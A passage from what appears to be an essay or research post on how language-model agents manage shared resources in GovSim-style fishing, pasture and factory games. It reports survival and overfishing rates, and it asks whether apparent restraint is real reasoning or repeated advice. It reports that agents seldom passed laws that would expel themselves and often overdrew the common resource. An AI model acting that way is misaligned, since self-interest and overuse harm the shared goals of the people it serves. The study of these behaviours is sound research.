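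The newer models probably show more restraint than those of 2024. Even without laws, 72.5% of Rehm's groups with plentiful fish lasted all 12 rounds with at least one member left. The nearest equivalent in GovSim, the survival rate, averaged about 13% across the 13 models in the table above. But the rules differ, and Rehm tested only fishing, which was also the easiest scenario for the older models. Several of Rehm's eight models are small, cheap versions, so the best current models might do better, though perhaps not reliably. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't dependably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

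The lake that falls to 28 can feed exactly four agents, not five. Agents often proposed laws to expel a member, then voted the proposals down. When the preview of a law named the agent it would remove, only 1.6% passed. Rehm tried three ways to raise the 2.5% survival rate.

- Letting agents reason at greater length raised it to 27.5%. Every one of these successes involved removing members, and a measure of overfishing fell from 57.7% to 35.0%.
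- Starting the group with 100 units of stored resources also raised it to 27.5%. Most of the successful groups kept all five members, but overfishing stayed at 57.3%.
- Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15%, which is too small a change to rule out luck.

The result on stored resources is the most relevant to the dependence argument. The stores protected the agents from the consequences of overfishing without making them fish less, as we would expect if the premise about substitutes is right. The result for the single lawmaker is weak evidence against the hope that a unified agent would look after what it needs, though this agent controlled only the laws, not what the others caught.

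### Restraint or familiar advice?

Language models were trained on a lot of writing about overfishing and shared pastures, including Hardin's essay, on which Piatti and colleagues based one of their scenarios. A model that limits its catch to 10 tonnes may be working out the consequences, or it may be repeating advice common in similar stories. Both would look the same in the game, but they could lead to different behavior in an unfamiliar situation, where the model has no advice to repeat.

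The older models did better with fish than with sheep or factories, even though the arithmetic was identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is simpler because it involves only one quantity, whereas the pasture involves both grass and sheep. Another possible reason is that people may have written more advice about leaving fish in a lake than about limiting factory production. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a stricter version of the game that keeps all three scenarios but removes the conversation and the sentence about what would happen if everyone took too much. By contrast, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents see a warning when the fish fall below 40% of the lake's capacity and another at 20%. If a group stops fishing after such a warning, that doesn't show it would have noticed the danger by itself.

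The wording of instructions can also affect a model's choices more than anything like a settled value does. In one of Rehm's tests, agents voted on a law that would remove them from the group, and changing one sentence of the framing raised their approval from 2.5% to 91%. A model's concern for fish may be as easy to shift as its willingness to sacrifice itself.

All of these games also assume much of what the dependence argument has to prove. The agents need the resource, and except for Rehm's stored supplies, they have no other source. The games therefore mostly test the fourth premise, whether the agents have the patience and control to hold back. The failures are informative because the conditions otherwise strongly favour conservation.

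But GovSim's lake has only one kind of fish, so an agent can't preserve or destroy diversity in it. Piatti and colleagues say a future version could add multiple types of resource. If GovSim had included predators like the pike in the island's lake, a group could have raised its score by exterminating them.
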